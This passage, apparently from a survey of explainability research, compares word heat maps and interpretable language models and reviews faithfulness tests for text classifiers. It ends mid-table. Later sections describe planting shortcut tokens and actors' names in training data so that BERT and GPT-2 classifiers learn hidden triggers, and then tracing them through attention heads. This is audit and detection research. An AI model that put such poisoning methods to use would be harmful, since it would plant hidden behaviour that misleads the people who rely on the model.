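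In another experiment, participants repaired the worse classifier. Ten people each looked at ten posts, with ten highlighted words per post, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words, which gave ten new classifiers, and showed each of these to five more people. After a third round they had 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the participants did not know the web pages existed. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier needed less than 11 minutes of human work. When software chose the posts systematically, participants removed about 200 words, and at least half of the participants agreed on 174 of them.

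These are good results for an audit that took little effort. But the faults involved single words, such as header terms and the names of frequent posters, which highlighting shows clearly. A classifier that mishandled "not good" would have been much harder to catch. Also, no group chose between the classifiers after reading the posts without highlights, so the experiment does not measure how much the highlights added. Ribeiro and colleagues do mention an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and never noticed the problem.

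"Why Should I Trust You?" describes an experiment with photographs. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the same photographs with the regions important to the classifier's predictions marked, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

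Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, extended the case to a neural network and to whole collections of documents. They trained a small network and a linear SVM to sort newsgroup posts into twenty topics, with nearly equal accuracy (80.19% and 80.10%). They then used LRP to score every word in 7,532 test posts and listed the thirty highest-scoring words for each topic. The network's list for space began with "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA". The SVM's list included the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho", the last of which appeared in only nine training posts, all of them about space. An auditor could see from these lists, without reading thousands of heat maps, that the SVM relied partly on names, which the accuracy figures don't show.

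They also tested the scores by deleting up to 50 words from each post, starting with the highest-scoring words. The network's accuracy fell faster with LRP scores than with scores from a gradient method or with random deletion. When the network had misclassified a post, deleting the words that LRP marked as evidence against the true topic often corrected the error.

Arras and colleagues claim that the network is "more comprehensible for humans" than the SVM, but they did not test this on people. Their evidence is an index of explanatory power. To compute it, they multiply each word's vector by the word's score, add up the results for each document, and measure how often documents with similar totals share a topic. The network gets 0.808 and the SVM 0.798. However, the network's figure uses a separate score for each of the 300 numbers in a word's vector. With one score per word, which is all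 that a heat map can show, the network gets 0.785, less than the SVM.

The comparison of their maps, which uses a single post about space, has a similar problem. In the maps of evidence for or against the label "medicine", the SVM's highlights "the", "is" and "of", while the network's concentrates on meaningful words, and the researchers count this in the network's favour. But a linear SVM's output is a sum over words, so its scores show exactly how much each word contributed. Its map looks worse because the SVM really does rely on "the". That is useful for an auditor to know because it is a reason to distrust the classifier rather than the map.

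### Building the explanation into the model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining a model after the fact is the wrong approach for decisions such as bail or medical treatment. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it and could replace it. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

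Even an explanation that always agrees with the model can mislead. Suppose a model predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested again, using only age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the available data, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race. A judge who read the second model as an explanation of the first would wrongly conclude that the first uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending.

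Critics of heat maps object that they show which parts of an input a network uses but not how it uses them. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its map for "transverse flute". Similarly, a map of "not good" can't show that "not" reverses the meaning of "good".

If interpretable models were much less accurate, analysts might have to put up with all this. Rudin denies that they generally are. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors as input. A model with three rules has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest within two years for

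- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The general argument is that a finite dataset usually allows many models of about the same accuracy. If that set is large and varied, it probably includes at least one that people can read. Rudin suggests a law that would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

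But a text, unlike a table, has no meaningful columns such as "age" or "prior offences". Rudin makes the claim about accuracy mainly for data with meaningful features and treats images as a separate, harder challenge. Ribeiro and colleagues had already objected that a linear model with five to ten features is unsuitable for text. The results of Arras and colleagues support both sides. Their linear SVM matched the network, as Rudin would expect, but its vocabulary of 70,631 words gave it too many weights for anyone to take in.

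The argument that explanations must be wrong also applies to some heat maps more than others. It works against LIME, which fits a simpler substitute for the classifier. It doesn't work against leave-one-out scores, which correctly measure what happens when one word is removed, although this is a narrow question. Rudin discusses a network that read X-rays and had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on some images and identified the type of machine. Rudin concedes that either an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this.

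In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues try to show that Rudin's programme can work for language. They are from Guide Labs, which builds such models commercially, so they have a financial interest in the answer.

Madsen and colleagues blame the failures of post-hoc methods on training. Ordinary training rewards a model only for good predictions, so nothing makes its inner workings fit the questions people ask afterwards. Methods that remove words need the model to respond sensibly to a missing word. If its training texts had no missing words, its response may only show how it handles strange input. Gradients describe the effect of a tiny change, while readers usually want to know the effect of removing the whole word. Two equally accurate models can also give contradictory explanations of the same text, so even a faithful explanation depends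 on which model training happened to produce. Rudin was optimistic about the abundance of equally good models because one of them is probably readable, but Madsen and colleagues see it as a reason to decide before training what the explanations will consist of.

They call a model inherently interpretable if its training ensures five conditions:

- **Nativeness:** the things that receive scores are part of the calculation that produces the output.
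- **Agreement:** the scores predict how far the output will move when someone changes the input or the model's internal values, to within a tolerance ξ.
- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for those changes.
- **Interpretation:** the descriptions that people read are accurate.
- **Coverage:** the scored parts account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the software reports the remainder.

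Whether a heat map's scores agree with the classifier's behavior depends on which changes to the text are considered. For "not good", leave-one-out scores correctly predict the effect of deleting either word alone, but not both, while Shapley values correctly predict only the effect of deleting both. A method can therefore meet the condition only for a stated set of changes, so Madsen and colleagues include that set in their definition.

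Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and generates text. Before it produces a token y, it computes the token's raw score as a sum:

ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, such as "medicine" or "step-by-step reasoning", and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts leave unexplained. If "medicine" contributes 1.8, "sports" −0.3 and the remainder 0.5, the score is 2.0, and switching off "medicine" lowers it to exactly 0.2. The explanation matches the model's behavior perfectly because the model calculates the score by adding up these contributions. But a concept's name can still be wrong. Madsen and colleagues describe a "sports" variable that also carries hidden information about gender, so its contribution is correct but its label misleads analysts.

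The names come from a largely automatic process in which a language model tagged 44 million short passages and software grouped and merged the tags into 33,732 concepts. Nine people looked at the words most typical of the passages for each of 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and were incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated the machine's names at least as highly as names written by other people. This is decent evidence that the names fit the passages. It doesn't show that the corresponding variables inside Steerling-8B contain what their names suggest, though automated measures of that improved as the researchers trained larger models.

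Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The part that handles concepts makes up 4% of its parameters. In training runs that spanned a thousandfold range of computing power, the penalty for interpretability stayed small and did not grow. These results suggest that interpretable language models don't have to be weak. But a company can't convert a fine-tuned BERT classifier into a Steerling, because someone has to train a Steerling from scratch on more than a trillion tokens with concept labels attached. Adding interpretability constraints only during fine-tuning is possible but gives weaker guarantees.

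Steerling-8B can also produce a word heat map by the old method of leaving out one word at a time, but it was trained on texts with masked words, so a mask is a familiar input. Madsen and colleagues accept that word scores are informative if the model has learned to handle missing words, which puts them closer to Ribeiro and colleagues on this point than their rhetoric suggests. However, masked training does not address interactions between words.

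### Judging the explanation by the decision

A model could meet all five conditions and still not help a moderator. Guo and colleagues therefore ask how much an explanation could improve her decisions and how much it actually does. They define three values. To illustrate them with invented numbers, suppose that 30% of the posts in a queue break the rules, and that a moderator gets a payoff of 1 for each correct decision and 0 for each mistake.

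| Who decides | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Someone who leaves every post up without reading | 0.70 |
| Moderators who see the post and the label | 0.85 |
| Moderators who see the post, the label and the map | 0.87 |
| An ideal reader of the post | 0.95 |

The theoretical value is the gap between the ideal reader and the person who reads nothing, here 0.25. It is the upper limit for every explanation on this task. The human-complementary value is the part of that gap that people have not already closed. To calculate it, Guo and colleagues compare the ideal reader of the post with an ideal reader who sees only the moderators' decisions. If the best use of those decisions is to follow them, the value is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. The behavioural value is how much the map improves decisions in practice, here 0.87 − 0.85 = 0.02. It is measured with an experiment that gives the map to some moderators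 at random.

In this example, the heat map produces a fifth of the possible improvement. If the moderators had already scored 0.94 without it, researchers could have learned very little about heat maps from a disappointing result, because there was almost no room to improve. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers should find out how much room there is before they run a study. They reanalyzed two earlier user studies and found that the room for improvement differed greatly between them.

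Their proof that a heat map adds nothing for an ideal reader rests on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce signal B from signal A without any further knowledge of the true state, then A is at least as useful as B for every possible decision. The proof applies this twice:

1. From the text and the label, a computer can produce the map, since the map is a function of the two. So the text and label are at least as useful as the text, label and map together.
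2. From the text, label and map, anyone can get the text and label by throwing the map away. So all three together are at least as useful as the text and label.

Each is at least as useful as the other, so they are equally useful. Guo and colleagues also state a more surprising corollary. The label is a function of the text, so it too adds nothing for an ideal reader who has the whole text. The proof is therefore no more an argument against heat maps than against classifiers. It shows that both help people only by making up for human limits, so their designers should know which limits they have in mind.

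Guo and colleagues describe two limits that a map could make up for. Some readers take in the text only imprecisely, perhaps because it is long, and a map may give them the same information with less effort. Others understand the text but choose carelessly, and may do better if the map helps them judge when to accept the label. A common way to judge this is to check whether the highlighted words are the ones they would have relied on themselves. A map cannot help someone who knows nothing about how words relate to violations, or about how often the classifier is right, because that person has no basis for assessing the highlights. A new moderator who hasn't learned the policy is close to this position.

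Rudin would object that a good decision can require knowledge of the model as well as the case. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to take that into account themselves. A judge who doesn't know this may assume that the score already includes it. The ideal reader in the proof avoids this problem because she knows all the relevant probabilities, but real judges have to learn what the score leaves out. An experiment could measure the benefit of knowing the model only if it ran long enough for people to learn how the model behaves.

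### Whether the reader has to verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers another, simpler theory of when explanations help. It claims that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the model's answer is right. Its standard is "complementary performance", meaning that the person and the model together do better than either would alone.

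Their ideal example is a maze in which a person must decide whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and software answers "yes" and draws the path. Finding a path is slow but checking one is quick, so the person can accept correct answers and spend her time on the others. With explanations like this, even a very inaccurate assistant is useful. Suppose it is right 10% of the time, and a person who is 80% accurate on her own can always tell when it is right. She accepts those answers and works out the rest herself, so her overall accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

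Highlighted text can work the same way. If the question is where Einstein was born and the software highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted source, the reader needs to check nothing else. Fok and Weld contrast this with a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A classifier wrongly labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights look convincing, so the reader can discover the mistake only by reading the review. Fok and Weld add that when the label is right but the highlights are odd, a reader may reject a correct answer. Even if she doesn't, she has to judge the text from scratch and saves no time.

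On this theory, the value of a heat map depends on the label. A lawyer's assistant looking for emails that mention a merger can confirm "relevant" from one highlighted sentence, but no highlight can confirm "not relevant", because the mention might be anywhere else in the email. Likewise, in the maze, a faulty path doesn't prove that no good path exists. Heat maps help even less with most moderation questions, because whether a post is harassment usually depends on the whole post.

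Fok and Weld cite 29 results from earlier user studies as evidence. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the model's answer, the person and model together beat either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without explanations. Five of the 24 involved highlighted text. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made those judgments after the results were public, and the five results where they judged verification possible involve mazes and question answering, where people can often check an answer without an explanation.

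Guo and colleagues reject the theory as too narrow. They argue that verifiability matters only when the explanation directly reveals the right answer, and that explanations can help in other ways. For example, a notice that the classifier is right only 60% of the time is the same for every post, so it can't verify any label, but it may still improve a moderator's decisions by making her rely more on her own reading. A map could do something similar if odd highlights tended to accompany wrong labels, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary map that marks punctuation whenever the classifier is wrong. Fok and Weld, who see verification as a matter of degree, could reply that such a map does let people roughly verify the answer. But if anything that helps a person judge the label counts as verification, the theory is close to being true by definition, and Fok and Weld grant that it may seem self-evident.

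The two teams also define success differently. Suppose that moderators who see the post and the label are right 80% of the time, that adding a map raises this to 84%, and that the classifier alone is right 90% of the time. Guo and colleagues would give the map a behavioural value of 0.04, while Fok and Weld would say it had failed, because the organisation would do better without the moderators. Fok and Weld suspect that many reported gains arise this way, with explanations merely persuading people to agree with a model that was more accurate than they were.

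### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers considered different uses of heat maps. Fok and Weld limit their claim to decisions about individual cases and say that explanations may be better suited to debugging and audits, which is how Ribeiro and colleagues used them in their experiments. Both groups could be right, in which case a company might give heat maps to its engineers but not to its moderators.

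The remaining disagreements are about facts. Ribeiro and colleagues treat a classifier's response to a text with missing words as good evidence of how the classifier works, but Madsen and colleagues suspect that for most models this response is partly an artefact. Researchers can investigate this by comparing models trained with and without such texts.

The case for auditing with heat maps also depends on which faults real classifiers have. Heat maps are good at showing that a classifier relies on names or header terms, but they may not reveal a fault in how it combines words. The successful experiments included no faults of that kind.

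Rudin expects interpretable models to lose almost no performance where the data have meaningful features. The loss of about 10% reported for Steerling-8B comes from general benchmarks. An organisation would need to know the loss on its own documents and labels, and weigh it against the harm from errors that a heat map fails to reveal.

Finally, if Rudin is right, people should decide better with a model whose explanations are exactly faithful than with a post-hoc approximation. Fok and Weld, however, consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. They cite two studies in which using an interpretable model instead of post-hoc explanations had no significant effect on how well people decided.

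## Whether a heat map matches what the classifier used

Researchers have two main ways to test whether a heat map is faithful. They can delete the highlighted words and see how much the classifier's predicted probability changes, or they can plant a pattern in the training data so that they know in advance which words the map should highlight.

### Deleting the highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out the two deletion measures that have since become standard. Both start from p, the probability of the label that the classifier chose for the full text:

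comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the classifier's confidence falls when the highlighted words are deleted, and sufficiency measures how much it falls when only those words are kept. If the classifier relied on the highlighted words, the first drop should be large and the second close to zero, so high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good.

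If the "not good" classifier's score f is the raw score for "positive" minus the raw score for "negative", then its score of −2 for "not good" corresponds to a probability of 0.881 for "negative".

| Highlighted | Full text | Highlighted words deleted | Highlighted words alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.762 | 0.381 |
| "good" | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.381 | 0.762 |
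| both | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0 |

Highlighting "not" scores better than highlighting "good" on both measures. The two rows mirror each other only because deleting one word out of two is the same as keeping the other. In the last row, deleting both words lowers the probability less than deleting "not" alone, because deleting only "not" leaves "good", which pushes the classifier towards "positive". A map can therefore score lower on comprehensiveness when it highlights more of what the classifier used.

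The measures also depend only on which words rank highest, not on their scores. Leaving a word out gives "not" and "good" scores of −4 and −2, while Shapley values give them −2 and 0. Both methods rank "not" first, so the measures rate them equally, although only the first method indicates that "good" mattered.

DeYoung and colleagues compared three scoring methods against random scores, using a classifier that combined BERT with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in sequence. The table gives their results for film reviews, averaged over maps that highlight the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The last column shows how well the scores pick out the words that people marked as evidence for the label.

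| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with people (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

The three methods ranked in opposite orders on comprehensiveness and agreement with people, so anyone who chose the method whose maps looked most sensible would have picked the one with the lowest comprehensiveness. On pairs of sentences, however, LIME ranked first on both measures. On a fact-checking dataset, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, hardly better than the 0.034 for random scores.

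### A broader comparison

Atanasova and colleagues covered more ground. They used pairs of sentences, film reviews and tweets, and for each task they trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words. They judged the scoring methods on five criteria:

- how well the scores agree with the words that people marked
- whether the scores reveal how confident the classifier is
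- how fast performance falls as software masks 10%, 20% and eventually all of the words, starting with the highest scores
- whether two networks of the same design get similar maps for a text when they process it in similar ways
- whether two texts get similar maps when one network processes them in similar ways

These are the averages over all five for BERT, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
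|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input (norm) | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gradient (norm) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| LIME | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Leaving a word out | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

Across the nine combinations of task and network, a gradient method always came first or second, while LIME came first twice. On film reviews, leaving a word out and sampled Shapley values both did worse than random scores.

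An average over five criteria is a poor guide for an auditor because it includes agreement with people as well as faithfulness. Atanasova and colleagues found that highly faithful methods did not necessarily agree well with people. But gradient methods also did best on the masking criterion alone, whereas in "ERASER" LIME had higher comprehensiveness than the gradient on all five datasets that used BERT. The studies used different classifiers and removed different numbers of words, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. However, different methods did better on two versions of the same basic test, which is a reason to examine the test more closely.

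### Deleted text is unfamiliar text

Ordinary training doesn't prepare a classifier for texts with gaps, which weakens both deletion tests and scoring methods that remove words. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an extreme example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose developers fine-tune BERT to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, so every word's score is p(word) − p(mask). Because the training data contained no mask tokens, p(mask) depends largely on accidents such as the network's random starting weights, and so does every score on the map.

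Hase and colleagues accept that the test is accurate, since this classifier's probability did fall when the word was removed and nothing else changed. They object that readers take a heat map to show what the classifier has learned to treat as evidence. Readers can't learn that from a number that would change if the developers restarted training from a different random seed.

The way in which software deletes a word also matters. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from film-review sentences in several ways and measured BERT's accuracy on what was left. Replacing the words with vectors of zeros cost up to 10 percentage points more accuracy than replacing them with mask tokens. (Atanasova and colleagues used a zero-valued token when leaving words out, which may be one reason why that method did so badly.)

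Their remedy is to train the classifier on reduced texts too, pairing every text with a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points. It raised accuracy on reduced texts by up to 22.9 points, and the method of deleting words almost stopped mattering.

It also changed the faithfulness scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.36. Hase and colleagues think the earlier figure was inflated, because deletions that drive an ordinary classifier's probability to an extreme are easier to find when the resulting texts are unlike those it was trained on.

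They also compared LIME with a program that tries random sets of words and keeps the set with the best score. With the same amount of computation, the random search had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons, though LIME had better comprehensiveness in seven. Deletion tests like these partly measure how much a scoring method resembles the test itself. The random search has an advantage because it optimises the same number that the researchers report. Leave-one-out scoring has a similar advantage. When a map highlights just one word, its comprehensiveness is by definition that word's leave-one-out score, measured in probability, so no other method can beat it.

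### Scores with different limits

Even if the deleted texts were perfectly familiar, it would be hard to say whether a comprehensiveness of 0.36 is good. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the best possible score depends on the classifier. They delete the words one at a time, in order of their scores, and average the fall in the output over all N steps:

AOPC = (1/N) · Σ [f(full text) − f(text without the first i words)]

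Deleting the highest-scoring words first measures comprehensiveness, and deleting the lowest-scoring words first measures sufficiency. The test used four toy classifiers that each output 1 when the words a, b, c and d are all present. The table shows the lowest and highest averages that any order of deletion can produce.

| Toy classifier | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0.4d | 0.50 | 0.75 |
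| 0.1b + 0.7c + 0.2d | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(a or b) + 0.3(c or d) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(a and b) + 0.3(c and d) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

For the classifier in the first row, the best order is d, b, a, c. The total fall in the output after each step is 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. The first two classifiers are sums, so their coefficients are the exact contributions of the words, and a map of the coefficients is perfectly faithful. Yet this map scores 0.75 for the first classifier and 0.90 for the second. The scores differ only because the second classifier concentrates its weight on a single word.

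Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by its limits:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A comprehensiveness of 0.60 becomes 0.40 for the classifier in the first row, 0.45 for the second, and 1, the highest possible score, for the third. The fourth classifier always scores above 0.60. For "not good", the limits are 0.381 and 0.571, so although 0.571 sounds mediocre, no map can score higher.

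Real classifiers differ just as much. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the highest possible score was typically about 0.8 for one BERT classifier and about 0.3 for a classifier built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Normalising the scores often changed which classifier seemed to have the most faithful maps, but rarely changed the order of the scoring methods for a single classifier. An organisation can therefore probably use the raw scores to choose a scoring method for the classifier it already has, but it can't use them to choose the more explainable of two classifiers.

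Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compared raw scores across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues. The criticism seems fair. When LIME's comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 0.52 to 0.36, the best score Hase and colleagues could find by any method also fell, from 0.73 to 0.48. LIME's score rose from about 71% of the best known score to about 76%, so its maps may have become no less faithful.

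Finding the exact limits for a text of N words means trying all N! orders of deleting them. An approximate search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step takes about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for one of 512. On one dataset of news articles, the search had to keep 1,000 orders instead of the usual five to give stable results, so some comparisons will require too much computation to be practical.

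### Training the classifier on masked text

Three years before Steerling-8B, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, proposed changing the classifier to suit the test. They leave half of each training batch unmasked. In each text in the other half, they mask a random share of the tokens, between 0% and 100%, so the classifier trains on texts ranging from complete to fully masked.

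They fine-tuned RoBERTa in this way on 16 datasets and found no loss of accuracy on complete texts, although training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. They then checked whether masked texts were still unusual inputs for the classifiers. They tested the classifiers on texts with every token masked, where a sensible classifier should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Only the classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that. They also ran a statistical test on the network's internal vectors to detect whether the test texts differed from its usual inputs.

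With such a classifier, the deletion test runs as follows:

1. Score the words and mask the top 10%.
2. Score the remaining words again and mask the next 10%, and so on until nothing is left.
3. Compare the classifier's accuracy at each step with its accuracy when software masks words at random.

The repeated scoring deals with redundancy. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", either may be enough for the label, and the importance of one shows up only after the other has gone. The final score is the area between the two accuracy curves, which amounts to the average gap in percentage points. These are the results for short film-review sentences:

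| Method | With signs | Without signs |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the best masking order | 56.4 | n/a |
| Leaving a word out | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Gradient (norm) | n/a | 12.2 |
| Gradient × input | −3.7 | 7.1 |

Leaving a word out did very badly for Atanasova and colleagues but is now close to the top. Madsen and colleagues expected this, because the method works by masking and the classifier can now handle masks. But much of the lead comes from using signed scores. A signed method can mask the words in favour of the label and leave the words against it, which pushes the classifier to the wrong label, though signed gradient times input still did worse than random masking. Among methods without signs, leaving a word out leads integrated gradients by only three points.

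Madsen and colleagues could not test directly whether their training made the maps more faithful, because the same measurement on an ordinary classifier would have the problem their training was meant to remove. Their scores were higher than those from an older test that retrains the classifier after each round of masking, but they call this comparison imperfect. A statistical test also cannot prove that masked texts are familiar to the classifier, because failing to detect a difference does not rule one out.

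For most organisations, the bigger obstacle is that the method requires fine-tuning the classifier again. They can't use it on a classifier that a vendor offers only through an interface, and its results apply to the retrained classifier, not the original. The method also needs a mask token, which BERT and RoBERTa have but most text-generating models lack.

Madsen's doctoral thesis, *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing* (2024), concludes from this line of work that faithfulness normally depends on the model and the task, so a method that works for one model or task may fail for another, but that training with masks can make explanations consistently faithful. The first claim fits nearly all the evidence, but "consistently" is too strong given the result for signed gradient times input.

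### Planting the answer

Deletion tests have to infer which words the classifier used. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoid the inference by deciding in advance what the classifier will use. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a special token that settles the label.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the shortcut at random places and change the labels to match. Add the copies to the original dataset, which grows by 20%. Build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
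3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original, and check that they do about equally well on ordinary texts.
4. Check that the classifier trained with the shortcut gets nearly all of the shortcut test set right, while the other one does no better than chance.
5. Score the words of these texts with every method.
6. Count how many of the top-scoring tokens belong to the shortcut.

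Step 4 shows that the BERT classifiers trained with shortcuts used them. They classified at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts correctly, compared with 50% for those trained without shortcuts, and nothing else in these texts could have indicated the label.

The researchers used three types of shortcut. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, a token determines the label only if another token is also present. In the third, two tokens appear together and their order determines the label. For the two-token types, they also inserted single tokens into ordinary texts, so that one token alone would not indicate the label. This table shows the share of shortcut tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT, on Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not.

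| Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (norm) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Gradient (mean) | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Gradient × input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The plain gradient, one of the least computationally demanding methods, found almost all the shortcut tokens when the software combined each token's values with a norm. Its worst result over three datasets was 0.87. It missed more than half of the shortcut tokens when the software used a mean instead. Gradient times input did badly because Bastings and colleagues added up the 768 products for each token, which ranks tokens in the same order as averaging them. Atanasova and colleagues, who tested methods by deletion rather than with planted shortcuts, had also found that the norm worked well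 and averaging worked poorly.

Integrated gradients with the all-zero baseline that its inventors recommend for text did no better than gradient times input. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, so a rough approximation of the integral did not cause the weak result.

The ranking did not hold for an LSTM, another kind of network. Gradient times input found every one-token shortcut, while the gradient's norm found only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts. Gradient times input did much worse on harder cases, finding only 35% of the tokens when context mattered and the texts were long film reviews.

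An auditor who suspects that a BERT classifier is relying on a word or pair of words that gives away the label now has good reason to use a heat map of the gradient's norm. She may not notice the highlighted tokens or understand their role, though, and the map won't show her which label the shortcut favours.

These results may not extend to other classifiers or other kinds of shortcut. Madsen and colleagues object that a score from a classifier with a planted shortcut doesn't measure faithfulness for the classifier an organisation runs. The planted tokens were also unusually easy to find, since they never appeared in the original texts and a complete shortcut always indicated the correct label. Real shortcuts are rarer and less reliable. Bastings and colleagues tested only shortcuts made of words because they doubted that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen heat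 maps.

### Following a shortcut through the network

Eshuijs and colleagues tested a more realistic case by planting actors' names in film reviews. They put the names in 72 of nearly 25,000 training reviews (0.3%) and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The classifier got 84% of positive reviews right with their original names, but only 54% when the name associated with negative reviews replaced them. Replacing the names in negative reviews with the one associated with positive reviews reduced accuracy from 70% to 33%.

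They then looked for the parts of the network responsible for the shortcut. They ran the classifier on a review with the planted name and again with an ordinary name of the same length. They repeated the first run with one component's output replaced by its output from the second, and recorded how much the gap between the two label scores changed. Replacing the output of a component that carries the shortcut should change the gap a lot.

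This pointed to the network's first layer and a few attention heads near the end. (An attention head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer.) The first layer seems to add information to the name's vector, which the late heads then use to shift the output towards a label. A test in the other direction supported this explanation. When the researchers used ordinary names but copied in these components' outputs from the planted name, accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 for the planted name itself. These components therefore account for somewhat more than half of the effect.

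Eshuijs and colleagues built a scoring method from this finding. It selects the heads that move the label scores most. For each token, it multiplies the attention that a head pays to the token by the evidence for a label that the head would carry over from it, and adds up the results:

score = Σ (attention to the token) × (label evidence carried from the token)

The comparison of the new method with LIME and integrated gradients used 1,000 positive reviews. Each method scored the name in every review, once with the planted name and once with an ordinary one. A good method should score the planted names higher. The new method and LIME were about equally good at ranking planted names above ordinary ones, and both beat integrated gradients. The new method left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, which makes it easier to pick a cutoff when nobody knows where the shortcuts are. It also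 needs one run of the classifier, while LIME used 3,000.

The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because its inventors designed it after studying this type of shortcut in this model. They also point out that the method could mislead, because a network that processes a sentence correctly may store its classification at the final full stop, which the method would then highlight. In a review that gives a film "4/10", the method scores the "10" higher than the "4", because the rating is clear only once both numbers have appeared.

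Switching off the selected heads gave the best evidence that they were the right components. Accuracy rose by 18.5 points on positive reviews with the complaint name and by 30.2 points on negative reviews with the praise name, but changed by less than one point on reviews with their original names. An engineer can't run this kind of check from a heat map alone, because the map shows which word mattered but not which part of the network to change.

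### Importance and direction

A heat map with signed scores is meant to show how much each word mattered and which label it favoured. Xie and Al-Moubayed's *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) tested these separately and found that a method can get one right and the other wrong.

The researchers scored features inside GPT-2 Small instead of words. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the vector in one of GPT-2's layers as a combination of 32,768 features, most of which are zero for any given sentence. The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, and used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's output. They then increased 116 of the features, one at a time, and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for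 "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

The table shows the correlation between the scores and the measured effects for a linear probe. For importance, the researchers ignored the signs.

| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
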